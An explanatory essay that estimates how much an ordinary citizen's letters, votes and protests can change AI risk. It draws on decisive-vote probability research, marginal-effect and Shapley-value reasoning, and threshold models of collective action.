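# How much can an ordinary citizen affect AI safety?

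## What it means for one person to make a difference

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or systems that humans can no longer control. Specialists in AI companies, universities and governments do most of this work, but many other people are worried too. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. How much any one of them can do depends partly on politics and partly on how many people act, because almost everything one person can do works, if it works at all, in combination with many others doing the same.

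An ordinary citizen here means someone who does not work in AI or government, has no public platform and does not donate large sums of money. This excludes a senator's aide, an engineer at OpenAI and a podcaster with a large audience, but includes nearly everyone else. An AI safety outcome is a change in the chance or severity of serious harm from advanced AI. Shifts in opinion and new laws may lead to safety outcomes, but they don't count as outcomes themselves. If the 64% in the poll rose to 80%, the danger would stay the same until someone with power over AI systems did something differently.

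### What a citizen can do

Citizens can act on AI safety as they do on other causes, by voting, contacting lawmakers, signing petitions, marching, boycotting a company's products, making small donations, persuading friends, and campaigning locally, for instance over a planned data center. Advocacy groups have made some of these very easy. Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* web page finds a visitor's federal and state representatives and helps send them a message in two steps. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* asks people to back that bill in Congress.

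Most people do little beyond voting. Verasight's *Most Americans voted in an election over the past two years* (2026) reports that 72% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in March 2026 said they had voted in the past two years. About 24% had contacted a public official or attended a political forum, 17% had donated to a candidate or cause, 17% had worked with others on a local problem, and 12% had joined a protest, march or rally. One in five had done nothing on the survey's list.

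A small group does much of the contacting. Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, sorted US adults into four groups by how they take part in public life. In the most active group, which makes up 9% of adults, 65% had contacted an elected official in the past year. Pew Research Center's chart from the same survey puts the figure at 13%, 7% and 3% in the other groups. Weighting by group size, roughly one adult in eight had contacted an official, and nearly half of those people came from the most active 9%. (For most respondents the year in question included the 2024 presidential election, so quieter years may look different.)

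The numbers for AI are far smaller. Resistbot's open letter to Congress, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, had 1,577 signers toward a goal of 2,000. About 300 people came to the biggest protest the campaign group PauseAI had held by February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Boycotts are harder to count. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults deliberately limit their AI use, but mostly because of concerns about privacy and security. When someone avoids a chatbot for fear of leaking personal data, the company loses a little revenue but gets no message about safety testing.

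### From the act to the level of risk

These acts can affect AI safety only indirectly. An act must change what some decision-maker believes or has an incentive to do, the decision-maker must then change a law or a company decision, and that change must alter the level of risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, describes most of this process. In its account, campaigns about everyday concerns such as jobs and children raise the salience of AI (the weight people give the issue when they vote or act), salience creates "policy demand", and demand prepares the way for regulation. The regulation would still have to work to improve safety.

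In a hypothetical case with illustrative figures, 1,000 constituents write to an undecided lawmaker in favor of a bill to regulate AI companies. Together, their letters make the lawmaker 10 percentage points more likely to support it. There is a 1 in 50 chance that the lawmaker's support decides whether the bill becomes law, and the law would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.000002, so the campaign lowers the chance of catastrophe by two in a million.

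Because the links multiply, a weak one anywhere shrinks the whole effect. If companies can evade the law, so that it cuts the risk by only a hundredth as much, the campaign's effect is also a hundredth as large, however good the letters were. If the law does nothing, even a million letters achieve nothing, and if the law raises the risk, the campaign does harm. Whether the laws that citizens can win do lower the risk is a separate dispute. Doubling any one link doubles the effect, so a campaigner should work on whichever link is easiest to double.

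Few people make the final decisions about AI safety. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, choose what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Legislatures and executives can constrain them, and the ones that matter most are in the US and China, where nearly all of these companies have their headquarters. US states also matter. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), Congress was still exploring its options on AI safety in September 2026 while states went ahead with their own rules. In *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, however, Conn (2025) argues that governments cannot keep up with the technology and that, for now, militaries and technical organizations, which write the standards engineers follow, are best placed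 to influence it. If that is right, writing to a lawmaker is a slow way to influence AI safety.

### Marginal effect, average effect and credit

Two in a million is what the whole campaign achieves. A single constituent deciding whether to write needs a different number, the marginal effect, which is the difference one more person's act makes, given what everyone else does. Let f(n) be the result when n people act. If n others write anyway, one more letter moves the result from f(n) to f(n+1). The writer seldom knows n in advance, so the marginal effect is an expected value:

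E[f(n+1) − f(n)]

The expected value of an act is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, summed over all results. The value of a vote, given the small probability that it decides an election, can be calculated this way. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) argues that a person's reasons to join a collective effort should be proportional to the expected benefit. The paper uses this rule to rank lobbying decision-makers, helping to organize unions and turning out voters in tight elections far above arguing with people from hostile echo chambers on social media.

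The average effect is simpler to work out, but it is often the wrong number to use. It is f(n) divided by n, which in the example is 10 percentage points divided by 1,000 letters, or 0.01 of a point each. The philosopher Derek Parfit's rescue cases, which Philosophy Now retells, show that an average can overstate or understate one person's effect. Suppose five people join a mission that saves a hundred lives, when four would have been enough. The fifth rescuer's equal share is 20 lives, but the same hundred people would have lived without that rescuer. Now suppose the mission fails unless all four available rescuers go. Each one's equal share is 25 lives, so a rescuer who could save 50 people alone elsewhere would seem to do better by leaving, but then the hundred people would die. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects equal shares on these grounds. A person can belong to a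 group that brings something about without their own act having any effect.

Campaigns understandably give credit to the group. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a federal preemption measure, which would have stopped states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Action Network's *Stop Congress from deregulating AI* credits the vote to Americans who "spoke up". Together they may have brought it about, but dozens of senators could have switched sides without changing the result, so it is hard to see how any single letter could have been decisive.

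Some people find it perverse to give every member of a successful group a score of zero. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, to the usual comparison between the world with a person and the world without. The formula takes every order in which the group could have assembled and averages what each member adds on arrival. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, illustrate it with two farmers who can lift a lump of hardened magma only together. Whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds one lifted lump, so each farmer gets half the credit. (They also warn that charity evaluators never have enough information to apply the formula properly.)

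The Shapley value seems the fairer rule for dividing credit afterwards, but a constituent who wants to know what will happen if they stay silent needs the marginal effect. When people can decide as a group, the marginal effect should be calculated for the whole group. An organizer who brings in 200 letters should compare f(n+200) with f(n), and that difference can be large even when each letter alone would have done nothing.

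### Three pathways, and what letter number 300 is worth

The difference between the marginal effect and the average depends on the shape of f. Sociologists call f a production function, and *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) distinguishes straight lines, steps, and curves that flatten or steepen as more people contribute. Each of the main accounts of how citizens influence decisions can be stated as a claim about f.

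In the additive pathway, each further act adds roughly the same small amount, so f is a straight line. If 299 other people write letters, one more letter adds 0.01 of a point, and it would add the same if 2 or 999 others wrote.

In the threshold pathway, acts change nothing until they reach a certain number, and then they change a great deal. Suppose the lawmaker ignores the issue until the 500th letter, which produces the full 10-point change. If 299 other people write, one more letter changes nothing. It also changes nothing if all 999 other constituents write, because their letters are already enough. A letter makes a difference only if exactly 499 others write, and it then makes the full 10-point difference.

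If a writer doesn't know how many other letters will be sent and thinks every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, their letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. Its expected effect is a thousandth of 10 points, or 0.01 of a point, the same as in the additive pathway. Kagan makes this argument about a butcher who orders 25 more chickens after every 25th sale. Each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so its expected effect is one chicken.

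Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people usually know more than this. He imagines a man who has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 T-shirts a month for years and would print more only if sales reached 18,001. One extra purchase has essentially no chance of mattering, because sales normally fall far short of that number. The same applies to the letters. If a writer expects about 300 others to write, give or take 30 (the standard deviation of a bell curve), the chance that exactly 499 do is about four in a trillion. If the writer instead expects about 500, with the same spread, the chance is about 1 in 75, and the letter is worth 0.13 of a point, thirteen times its additive value.

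*When is inefficacy objectionable?* (2020) suggests also comparing the number of people needed with the number willing to join. If a campaign needs more than 400 letters but only 400 constituents would ever write, the whole campaign fails, so it is no puzzle that one letter makes no difference. All of this ignores the possibility that one writer prompts others to write.

In the elite-mediated pathway, citizens influence decisions only through lawmakers, officials, company insiders, experts, journalists or donors. Suppose the lawmaker never reads the mail and relies on a trusted adviser, who has a 1 in 10 chance of passing the letters on. If the letters do reach the lawmaker, each adds 0.01 of a percentage point as before, so letter number 300 adds 0.001 of a point on average. But if there are 1,000 letters, one that persuaded the adviser enough to raise the chance of passing them on from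 1 in 10 to 2 in 10 would add a whole percentage point, as much as 1,000 ordinary letters. *Ways to take action*, from the advocacy group ControlAI, seems to follow similar reasoning when it tells supporters to approach lawmakers' key staff, whom it calls "often more accessible and influential".

In percentage points of the lawmaker's support, the example comes out as follows:

| Pathway | All 1,000 letters | Letter number 300, with 299 others | One letter, with 999 others |
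|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Threshold at 500 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Elite-mediated, 1 in 10 chance | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Real decision-makers may not fit any of these shapes neatly, and the shape can depend on who is asking. Oliver and colleagues imagine residents phoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call raises the chance of a repair to 0.4, the second raises it to 0.7, and by the sixth it is 0.9, after which further calls add almost nothing. In a poor minority area with little political clout, 20 calls raise the chance to only 0.01 and 40 calls to 0.1, but 60 calls raise it to 0.9. On those numbers, the first call from the middle-class area adds 800 times as much to the chance of a repair as the average call among the first 20 from the poor area.

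A constituent who doesn't know which pathway applies can still roughly estimate a letter's value by averaging across them. If the three versions in the table are equally likely and 299 other people are certain to write, the letter is worth about 0.004 of a point, nearly all of it from the chance that influence is additive. If the constituent instead expects about 500 letters, give or take 30, the letter is worth about 0.05 of a point, nearly all of it from the chance that there is a threshold at 500.

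## The view that a small chance of deciding an election can be worth a lot

Voting is the political act whose effect is easiest to estimate. A candidate in a two-way race needs more than half the votes, and polls give some idea of how close the count will be, whereas someone writing to a lawmaker has to guess whether the lawmaker will start to listen at 50 letters or 5,000. A single vote is very unlikely to decide a large election. The case for voting is that the result can matter so much, to so many people, that even a very small chance of changing it is worth an hour of someone's time.

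### The chance in a presidential election

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. States nearly always give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so a single vote decides the presidency only if the voter's state ties and the national result depends on that state.

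They started from a forecast based on state polls and simulated the election 10,000 times. The simulations allowed for errors shared across many states, since a national swing that the polls miss will show up nearly everywhere. For each state, they counted how often its electoral votes settled the national result. They then calculated the chance of a tie within the state, using only the simulations in which its votes were decisive.

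Large states are more likely to be needed but less likely to tie. California had an 18% chance of being needed and, if it was, a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie, for a combined chance of about 1 in 560 million. New Hampshire had less than a 1% chance of being needed but, if it was, a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie. One vote was most likely to decide the election in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where the chance was about 1 in 10 million. The average across all American voters was 1 in 60 million.

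These numbers vary a lot between elections. Gelman (2016) reported that a voter's chance of deciding the 2016 election was 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 or 3 million in most of the other swing states, and essentially zero in states like Oklahoma and Maryland.

### Working it out for a House race

The chance of an exact tie is simpler to estimate in an election with a single stage. It is about f(0.5)/n, where n is the number of other people voting and f is the forecast density of a candidate's vote share, or the height of the forecast curve at each share. This is because the possible shares are 1/n apart, and the chance that the share lands in a narrow band is the height of the curve times the width of the band.

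If a coin toss settles ties, an extra vote in a tied race turns a half chance of winning into a certainty, which is worth half a win. If n is odd, the others can't tie, but the candidate may be one vote behind. An extra vote then turns a certain loss into a tie, which is also worth half a win. Either way, the chance that voting rather than staying home changes the winner is about

f(0.5)/(2n)

Take a race for the US House of Representatives with 300,000 voters and a forecast error of 2 percentage points (the standard deviation of a bell curve). If the forecast is an even split, the curve has a height of about 20 at 50%, and 20 divided by 600,000 is about 1 in 30,000. The chance drops as the favorite's expected share rises:

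| Favorite's expected share | Chance with a bell curve | Chance with fatter tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 54% | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 4.5 million |

The last column uses a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the curve Gelman and colleagues chose for their own estimates. It gives very large polling errors a higher probability than a bell curve does. The choice of curve matters enormously in lopsided races but hardly at all in close ones, because a 10-point miss is nearly impossible under a bell curve. When Gelman and colleagues switched curves, their estimate for Utah went from about 1 in a quadrillion to 1 in 5 billion, while Ohio's barely changed. So 1 in 8 billion is probably far too low for the 60% race, though 1 in 4.5 million isn't very reliable either. A voter in a safe seat has a tiny fraction of the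 influence of a voter in a close one under either estimate.

### Why a bigger electorate doesn't make voting pointless

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in 2007 that, for anyone who cares about other people, voting can make sense in a nation as well as in a village. The chance of deciding an election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but the number of people the result affects grows in the same proportion, so the expected benefit to others stays roughly the same.

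The House formula shows the cancellation. If the better candidate is worth an average of b dollars to each of the n voters, the total benefit is b × n, and the expected benefit of one vote is

b × n × f(0.5)/(2n) = b × f(0.5)/2

The number of voters, n, cancels out, so in an even race with a 2-point error, a vote is worth about 10 times b whether there are 300,000 voters or 30 million. If b is $50, the vote is worth $500 to other people. If one side is expected to get 54% of the vote, that falls to about $67, and at 60% it falls to about a fifth of a cent, assuming a bell curve.

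A purely selfish voter gets almost none of this, since their own share of the benefit is $50 times 1 in 30,000. The argument applies only to voters who count benefits to strangers. Gelman (2007), in *Yes, it is rational to vote*, cites surveys in which people say they choose the candidate they think is better for the country rather than for themselves. Gelman supposes that a better president is worth $50 to each of 300 million Americans and calls the vote a $1.5 billion lottery ticket, but the product is actually $15 billion. At a 1 in 10 million chance of winning, a $15 billion ticket is worth $1,500.

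80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* starts from the federal budget instead. The US government spends about $17.5 trillion over four years, so a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing who runs it gives a voter expected influence over $1.75 million of spending. If the better candidate would spend the money only 1% more usefully, the vote's expected benefit is worth $17,500, which is still a good return on an hour spent voting.

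### Coin flips and the floor under the chance

Many philosophers think a vote's true value is close to zero. In an encyclopedia entry, Jason Brennan puts the expected benefit of a typical vote, even one cast for a good candidate, at well under a millionth of a cent. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett (2020) sets out to refute that entry. Elsewhere, Brennan imagines a presidential election with about 122 million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. On those assumptions, a vote is worth a fraction of a dollar with more than 2,600 zeros after the decimal point.

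The calculation treats each voter as a separate toss of a slightly weighted coin. Jason Brennan's blog post *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012) traces this approach to formulas that Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky published in 1993. Under these formulas, the chance of casting a decisive vote falls slowly as the electorate grows but drops sharply once either candidate has even a small lead. Jason Brennan also complained that Gelman had never explained what was wrong with the formulas.

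That complaint was fair at the time, but it now has a good answer. If elections worked like separate coin tosses, forecasters would never miss a half-point race, because separate tosses cancel out almost perfectly. With 122 million tosses, the standard deviation of the vote share is about 0.0045 percentage points, so a half-point lead is about 110 standard deviations. Barnett calculates that the underdog's chance of winning this supposedly close race is about the same as that of a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row.

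Real forecasting errors don't cancel out, because a pollster who is wrong about the 50.5% is wrong about every voter at once. The coin-flip model doesn't allow for this error, so its answer depends almost entirely on the probability the modeler chooses. Barnett shows that changing that probability from 50.5% to exactly 50% raises the value of the same vote to more than $1 million.

Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, avoids models of voters altogether and derives a floor for the chance. It needs only the number of other voters, n, and the underdog's chance of winning, p, and it assumes that the forecast curve has a single peak. The peak can't be on both sides of 50%, so on at least one side the possible results become more likely, or at least no less likely, all the way in to the tie. The whole of that side has a probability of at least p, spread over about n/2 possible results. The tie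 is at least as likely as the average result on that side, so its chance is at least

p ÷ (n/2) = 2p/n

Ord's floor compares a vote for one candidate with a vote for the other. If a vote is instead compared with staying home, the floor is half as high, or p/n. In the even House race, this worst case is 1 in 600,000, a twentieth of the forecast's 1 in 30,000 but still far higher than any probability from the weighted-coin model. Ord also cites a counterexample from his home country, Australia. In 1985, control of the upper house in the state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one province.

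The minimum chance of deciding an election is much lower for people in safe seats. When a commenter objected to the idea of a mathematical minimum, Gelman agreed in *A new argument for estimating the probability* that 1/n is far too high for a presidential vote in California. Ord's formula allows for this because p is nearly zero there.

Barnett gets a higher minimum for the chance of a tie by assuming that if the favorite loses, there is at least an even chance that the margin is under ten points. The margin was that small in 11 of the 12 upsets in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. Under this assumption, the chance of a tie is at least 10p/n, where p is the underdog's chance of winning, so it is at least 1/n whenever p is 10% or more. In Brennan's own example of a candidate worth $33 billion, a 1/n chance makes a vote worth about $135.

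Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, challenge the assumption, which both floors need, that the distribution of possible results has a single peak. Suppose the favorite will get about 52% of the vote if pollsters reached a certain group of voters and about 48% if they missed it. If we don't know whether they reached the group, a result near 50% is less likely than one near 48% or 52%. A late terrorist attack, or an endorsement that moves 4% of voters together, could have the same effect.

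They are right that this can happen, and the floors are not proven for real elections. How much it matters depends on how sharp the two peaks are. Suppose the forecast for the House race has two equally likely peaks, centered at 48% and 52%. If each peak has a spread of half a point, one vote has about a 1 in 22 million chance of changing the winner. With a spread of 1 point, the chance is 1 in 110,000. With 2 points, it is 1 in 50,000, and the two peaks have merged into one. House forecasts are rarely accurate to half a point even when the pollsters have reached everyone, so the dip between the peaks should usually be shallow.

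### When the count ends up in court

Jason Brennan raises a separate doubt. No large count is accurate to a single vote, and a candidate who loses by a few votes will demand a recount or sue. Lawyers, judges or officials may then end up choosing the winner, so Brennan concludes that it is artificial to talk about one vote being decisive at all.

Mississippi's 2026 Senate race looked for a while as if it would go that way. The day after the election, ABC News' *What to know about recounts in Mississippi* (2026) showed the Democrat, Scott Colom, leading the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith, by 65 votes, 462,857 to 462,792. Mississippi has no recount procedure. Skinner (2026) explains in *Scott Colom vs. Cindy Hyde-Smith* that a losing candidate there must persuade a federal court that someone violated a federal right, or ask the US Senate to judge the election.

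Colom's lead grew as officials counted the remaining ballots, and Hyde-Smith conceded. *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (Higham, 2026) gives the margin on November 12 as 5,611 votes, 474,742 to 469,131. No single voter decided the race, but voters had to choose without knowing the margin. Someone who expected an even race, give or take 2 points, should have put the chance that their vote would change the winner at about 1 in 95,000.

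The closest Senate race on record is a better example for Brennan, because its two-vote margin did not decide who won the seat. In New Hampshire in 1974, Higham writes, the Republican led by 355 votes at first, the Democrat by 10 after a recount, and the Republican by 2 after another. The Senate spent weeks examining ballots, and the state eventually held a new election, which the Democrat won by 27,000 votes.

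A disputed count spreads a vote's influence over a wider range of results without reducing its expected effect. According to Skinner, three of the 37 statewide recounts completed between 2000 and 2025 reversed the winner, and in all three the first margin was under 0.06% of the votes for the top two candidates. In a House race with 300,000 voters, that is 180 votes. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning a dispute rises in a straight line from zero when 180 votes behind to certainty when 180 ahead. Each extra vote within that range then adds 1/360 to the candidate's chance of taking the seat. The count is also about 360 times as likely to fall somewhere in the range as on any one margin, so the vote's expected effect is the same as if a single vote could decide the race.

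80,000 Hours makes the same point without arithmetic, saying that an extra vote makes a lawsuit less likely to succeed if the candidate is ahead and more likely to succeed if the candidate is narrowly behind. These effects cancel out unless the forecast curve changes sharply within a few hundred votes of a tie, and no forecast is that precise.

### Chances too small to bother with

Some people accept the arithmetic and still find it absurd to act on a chance of 1 in 100 million. Barnett admits to feeling this way at the polling station. He replies first that people who object in this way can no longer make the usual claim that voting fails a cost-benefit test, because they are rejecting the test itself. His second reply comes from Parfit, who imagined nuclear engineers who ignore every risk of one in a million or less. If each component of each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing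 a catastrophe on any given day, and there were many components and many reactors, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

Voting has the same structure. Gelman and colleagues estimate that 1,000 extra supporters turning out in New Mexico in 2008 would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of swinging the presidency, or about 1 in 6 million per voter. Under a rule of ignoring any chance below one in a million, each of the 1,000 should stay home, but an organizer who could drive them all to the polls should make the trip. A sensible rule wouldn't make the value of the same 1,000 ballots depend on who is deciding.

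The 1 in 30,000 chance of deciding a close House race isn't especially small by everyday standards. People wear seat belts on short drives, when the chance of a fatal crash is much lower. The estimate is also based on solid evidence, since researchers can compare polls with results and count how often elections come within a thousand votes of a tie.

The objection is stronger when the calculation includes AI, because no such record supports an estimate of the chance that one law prevents a catastrophe. Multiplying a guess by an enormous number of deaths can make almost any act look worthwhile. Barnett notes that philosophers have separate worries about how decision theory handles such cases. A voter can accept the estimated chance of deciding an election and still doubt the estimated chance that a law would prevent a catastrophe.

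### What a vote is worth for AI

80,000 Hours gives an example in which one presidential candidate brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war over four years and the other a 1 in 500 chance. If each American would pay $1 million to avoid dying in such a war, a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of electing the safer candidate is worth about $25,000 to other Americans. The arithmetic would be the same for an AI catastrophe, but a president can order a nuclear strike, and no member of Congress has that kind of control over AI.

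The effect of a House vote on AI risk depends on four numbers multiplied together:

- the chance that the vote changes the winner
- the gap between the two candidates' chances of supporting a good AI bill
- the chance that one member's support decides whether the bill becomes law
- the amount by which the law would cut the chance of a catastrophe

The candidates' positions are often close or vague. If one has promised to vote for the bill and the other to oppose it, their chances of supporting it might differ by 80 percentage points, allowing for broken promises. If both say that America should lead in AI and that children should be safe online, a careful reader might give one a 55% chance of supporting the bill and the other 45%. The difference is then 10 points, and the vote is worth one-eighth as much for AI as in the first case.

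A single legislator rarely decides a bill. In the earlier letter-writing example, an undecided lawmaker had a 1 in 50 chance of doing so, which is generous for an ordinary member. Ord's formula also works for legislatures. In a House of 435 members, if the less likely result on a bill has a 25% chance, each member has at least a 1 in 870 chance of casting the deciding vote. The true chance could be higher, but the Senate and the president also have to agree, so 1 in 1,000 seems a reasonable round number. Some votes aren't close, such as the 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against preempting state AI laws. Control of a chamber can matter more than any one bill, but a single seat rarely decides that either. When Colom won in Mississippi, Democrats had already secured the Senate without that seat.

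For the last number, keep the earlier assumption that the law cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and value each life at $7 million, roughly what 80,000 Hours says the US government will spend to save one. With the fatter-tailed curve, the AI value of one vote in the House race is then:

| Favorite's expected share | Clear difference on AI (80 points) | Vague difference (10 points) |
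|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,750 | $220 |
| 54% | $310 | $39 |
| 60% | $12 | $1.50 |

The dollar amounts are only as reliable as the assumptions about the law and the catastrophe. If the law did a hundredth as much good, every entry would be a hundredth as large. The ratios between the entries are more reliable. A vote in an even race between candidates who clearly differ on AI is worth more than a thousand times as much as a vote in a safe seat between candidates who are hard to tell apart.

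Voters also have to know which candidate is better. Liron and Enoch note that Brennan and Christopher Freiman raise this objection to Barnett, since a decisive vote for the wrong candidate does as much harm as a decisive vote for the right one does good. As 80,000 Hours points out, a vote by someone who is 75% sure is worth half as much as a vote by someone who is certain. At 60% it is worth a fifth as much, so the $1,750 vote is worth $350. Most voters know which side they are on when the issue is taxes or abortion, but experts disagree about whether particular AI laws would help, so 60% may be about right for a person who has read a few articles on AI.

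A voter can't choose one candidate's AI policy and another's health policy. If the better candidate on AI is also the one the voter prefers overall, AI adds a reason to turn out but doesn't change the choice. Otherwise, the voter has to weigh AI against other issues. Suppose the better candidate on AI would leave each of the 300,000 voters $50 worse off in other ways. In the even race, a vote for this candidate costs other people about $470 in expectation. A clear difference on AI, worth $1,750, would justify that cost, but a vague one, worth $220, would not. Ballots also don't record voters' reasons, so a winner who gained 2,000 votes because of AI may never find out.

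Switching a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, while casting an extra vote changes it by one. Someone who always votes, and who otherwise sees the two candidates as about equal, therefore has twice as much influence as the table suggests if they choose based on AI policy.

### Where the same ballot goes further

For most issues, a voter in a smaller electorate has a higher chance of deciding the result, but fewer people benefit, so the two effects cancel out. An AI catastrophe, however, would harm people far outside the district, and the size of the harm doesn't depend on how many people vote there. The value of a vote on AI risk therefore depends on how much power the office has over AI, divided by the number of voters.

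This can favor state offices. In an even race for governor with 5 million voters and the same 2-point error, one vote has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of changing the winner, far lower than in the House race. But a governor can often sign or veto a bill alone, and might have a 1 in 10 chance of deciding whether a state AI law takes effect, while a House member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding a federal one. On these estimates, a vote for governor is about six times as likely to decide an AI law as a vote for the House. It does more for AI safety unless the state law would do less than a sixth as much good as the federal one.

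Primaries, in which a party's supporters choose its candidate, can raise the value of a vote further. In a district where one party expects to win 60% of the vote in November, its primary effectively chooses the member of Congress. Suppose 40,000 people vote in that primary, two candidates are evenly matched, and the forecast error is 5 points because there has been little polling. One vote then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the nominee, roughly 450 times its chance of changing the result in November, even on the fatter-tailed curve. 80,000 Hours expects candidates to differ more in low-turnout elections and in primaries where only the most motivated people vote. Rivals within a party may also agree on taxes, abortion and most other issues that would normally outweigh AI, so a voter gives up less by choosing between them on AI.

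The main difficulty is finding out where candidates stand on AI. Few primary candidates have a detailed AI policy, and an evening spent searching for one is more work than voting. But one person can do the search for many voters. Someone who learns which candidate would support a good AI bill, and gets 500 neighbors who would otherwise have stayed home to vote for that candidate, has about a 1 in 20 chance of deciding the nomination.

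## The view that numbers matter only past a threshold

Outside elections, nobody knows how many marchers or signatures it would take to make Congress act on AI, or whether any number would be enough. Turnout depends on a separate threshold, because many people will march only if they expect enough others to join them.

### A crowd of 100 people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will join. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. The threshold is lower for people committed to the cause and higher for those with a lot to lose, such as teachers without tenure, whom Granovetter expects to wait for more strikers than tenured teachers would.

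Suppose 100 people are in a square. One has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in, those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 people are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals for the full riot and a "demented troublemaker" for the single window, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

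The same process can be written as

r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people taking part at step t, and F gives the share of people whose thresholds are at or below that level. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. For everyone to join, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less, at every level L short of the full crowd. The crowd with the gap fails this test at L = 1, because only one person in it has a threshold of 1 or less.

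One person can add anything from a single rioter to the whole riot, depending mostly on who else is waiting to join. In the crowd without a gap, the riot would stop at 50 people if the person with a threshold of 50 went home, so that person's presence adds 50 rioters. The person who breaks the first window adds all 100, and the person with a threshold of 99 adds only one. In the crowd with the gap, the first window-breaker adds only one. But if a newcomer broke a second window there regardless of what anyone else did, both people with a threshold of 2 would join and everyone else would follow. The same newcomer would add just one rioter to the crowd without a gap.

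The evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but the outcome can be just as sensitive with more natural ones. Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people take part. If it is 13, nearly everyone does. A survey of how people feel on average could not tell these two crowds apart.

Real people probably don't follow their thresholds so exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates crowds in which each person's chance of joining rises smoothly as participation approaches their threshold. At one of the noise levels in the paper, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining when only one person is rioting. Some people with higher thresholds also join early, so about four people on average would be rioting at the next step. The gap in thresholds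 would then rarely stop the riot from growing. A little randomness can even start a riot in a crowd where nobody has a threshold of 0.

This makes a single missing person much less important. In a large movement, somebody will usually fill a small gap, so one person is less likely to start the movement or to stop it by staying home. But a few impulsive joiners won't fill a wide gap, such as when 300 people will protest against AI companies in any circumstances and nearly everyone else is waiting for a crowd of 10,000.

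### Hidden preferences and critical mass

People's thresholds are hard to see, and people sometimes hide them deliberately. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for when people express views in public that differ from their private ones. In a dictatorship, someone who hates the government may still cheer at its parades because everyone else does. The government can then look secure even though most people would abandon it once enough others did. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

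This account is a poor fit for most citizens' views on AI. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and they don't risk prison by saying so. Hidden preferences are more plausible among people who have something to lose by speaking, such as a lawmaker who privately worries about extinction but doesn't want to sound like a crank. A big crowd might help that lawmaker speak up even if it persuaded nobody else.

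The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell studied a different question, who will make the first contributions. They use "critical mass" to mean a small group that contributes a great deal while most people contribute little or nothing. When early contributions achieve almost nothing and later ones achieve a lot, as with the poor neighborhood's calls about a pothole, an ordinary resident has little reason to call first. A few unusually motivated people may make the first 40 calls anyway, and after that each further call is worth making. When the first few calls have most of the effect, starting is easy, but everyone else can leave the job to the people who have already started.

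Oliver and Marwell later pointed out that a large population can be more likely to act than a small one, because it is more likely to contain enough of these people. If one adult in a million would spend a year organizing AI protests without pay, the US has over 250 such people and a typical town has none. What these people can do together matters more than the average adult's opinion.

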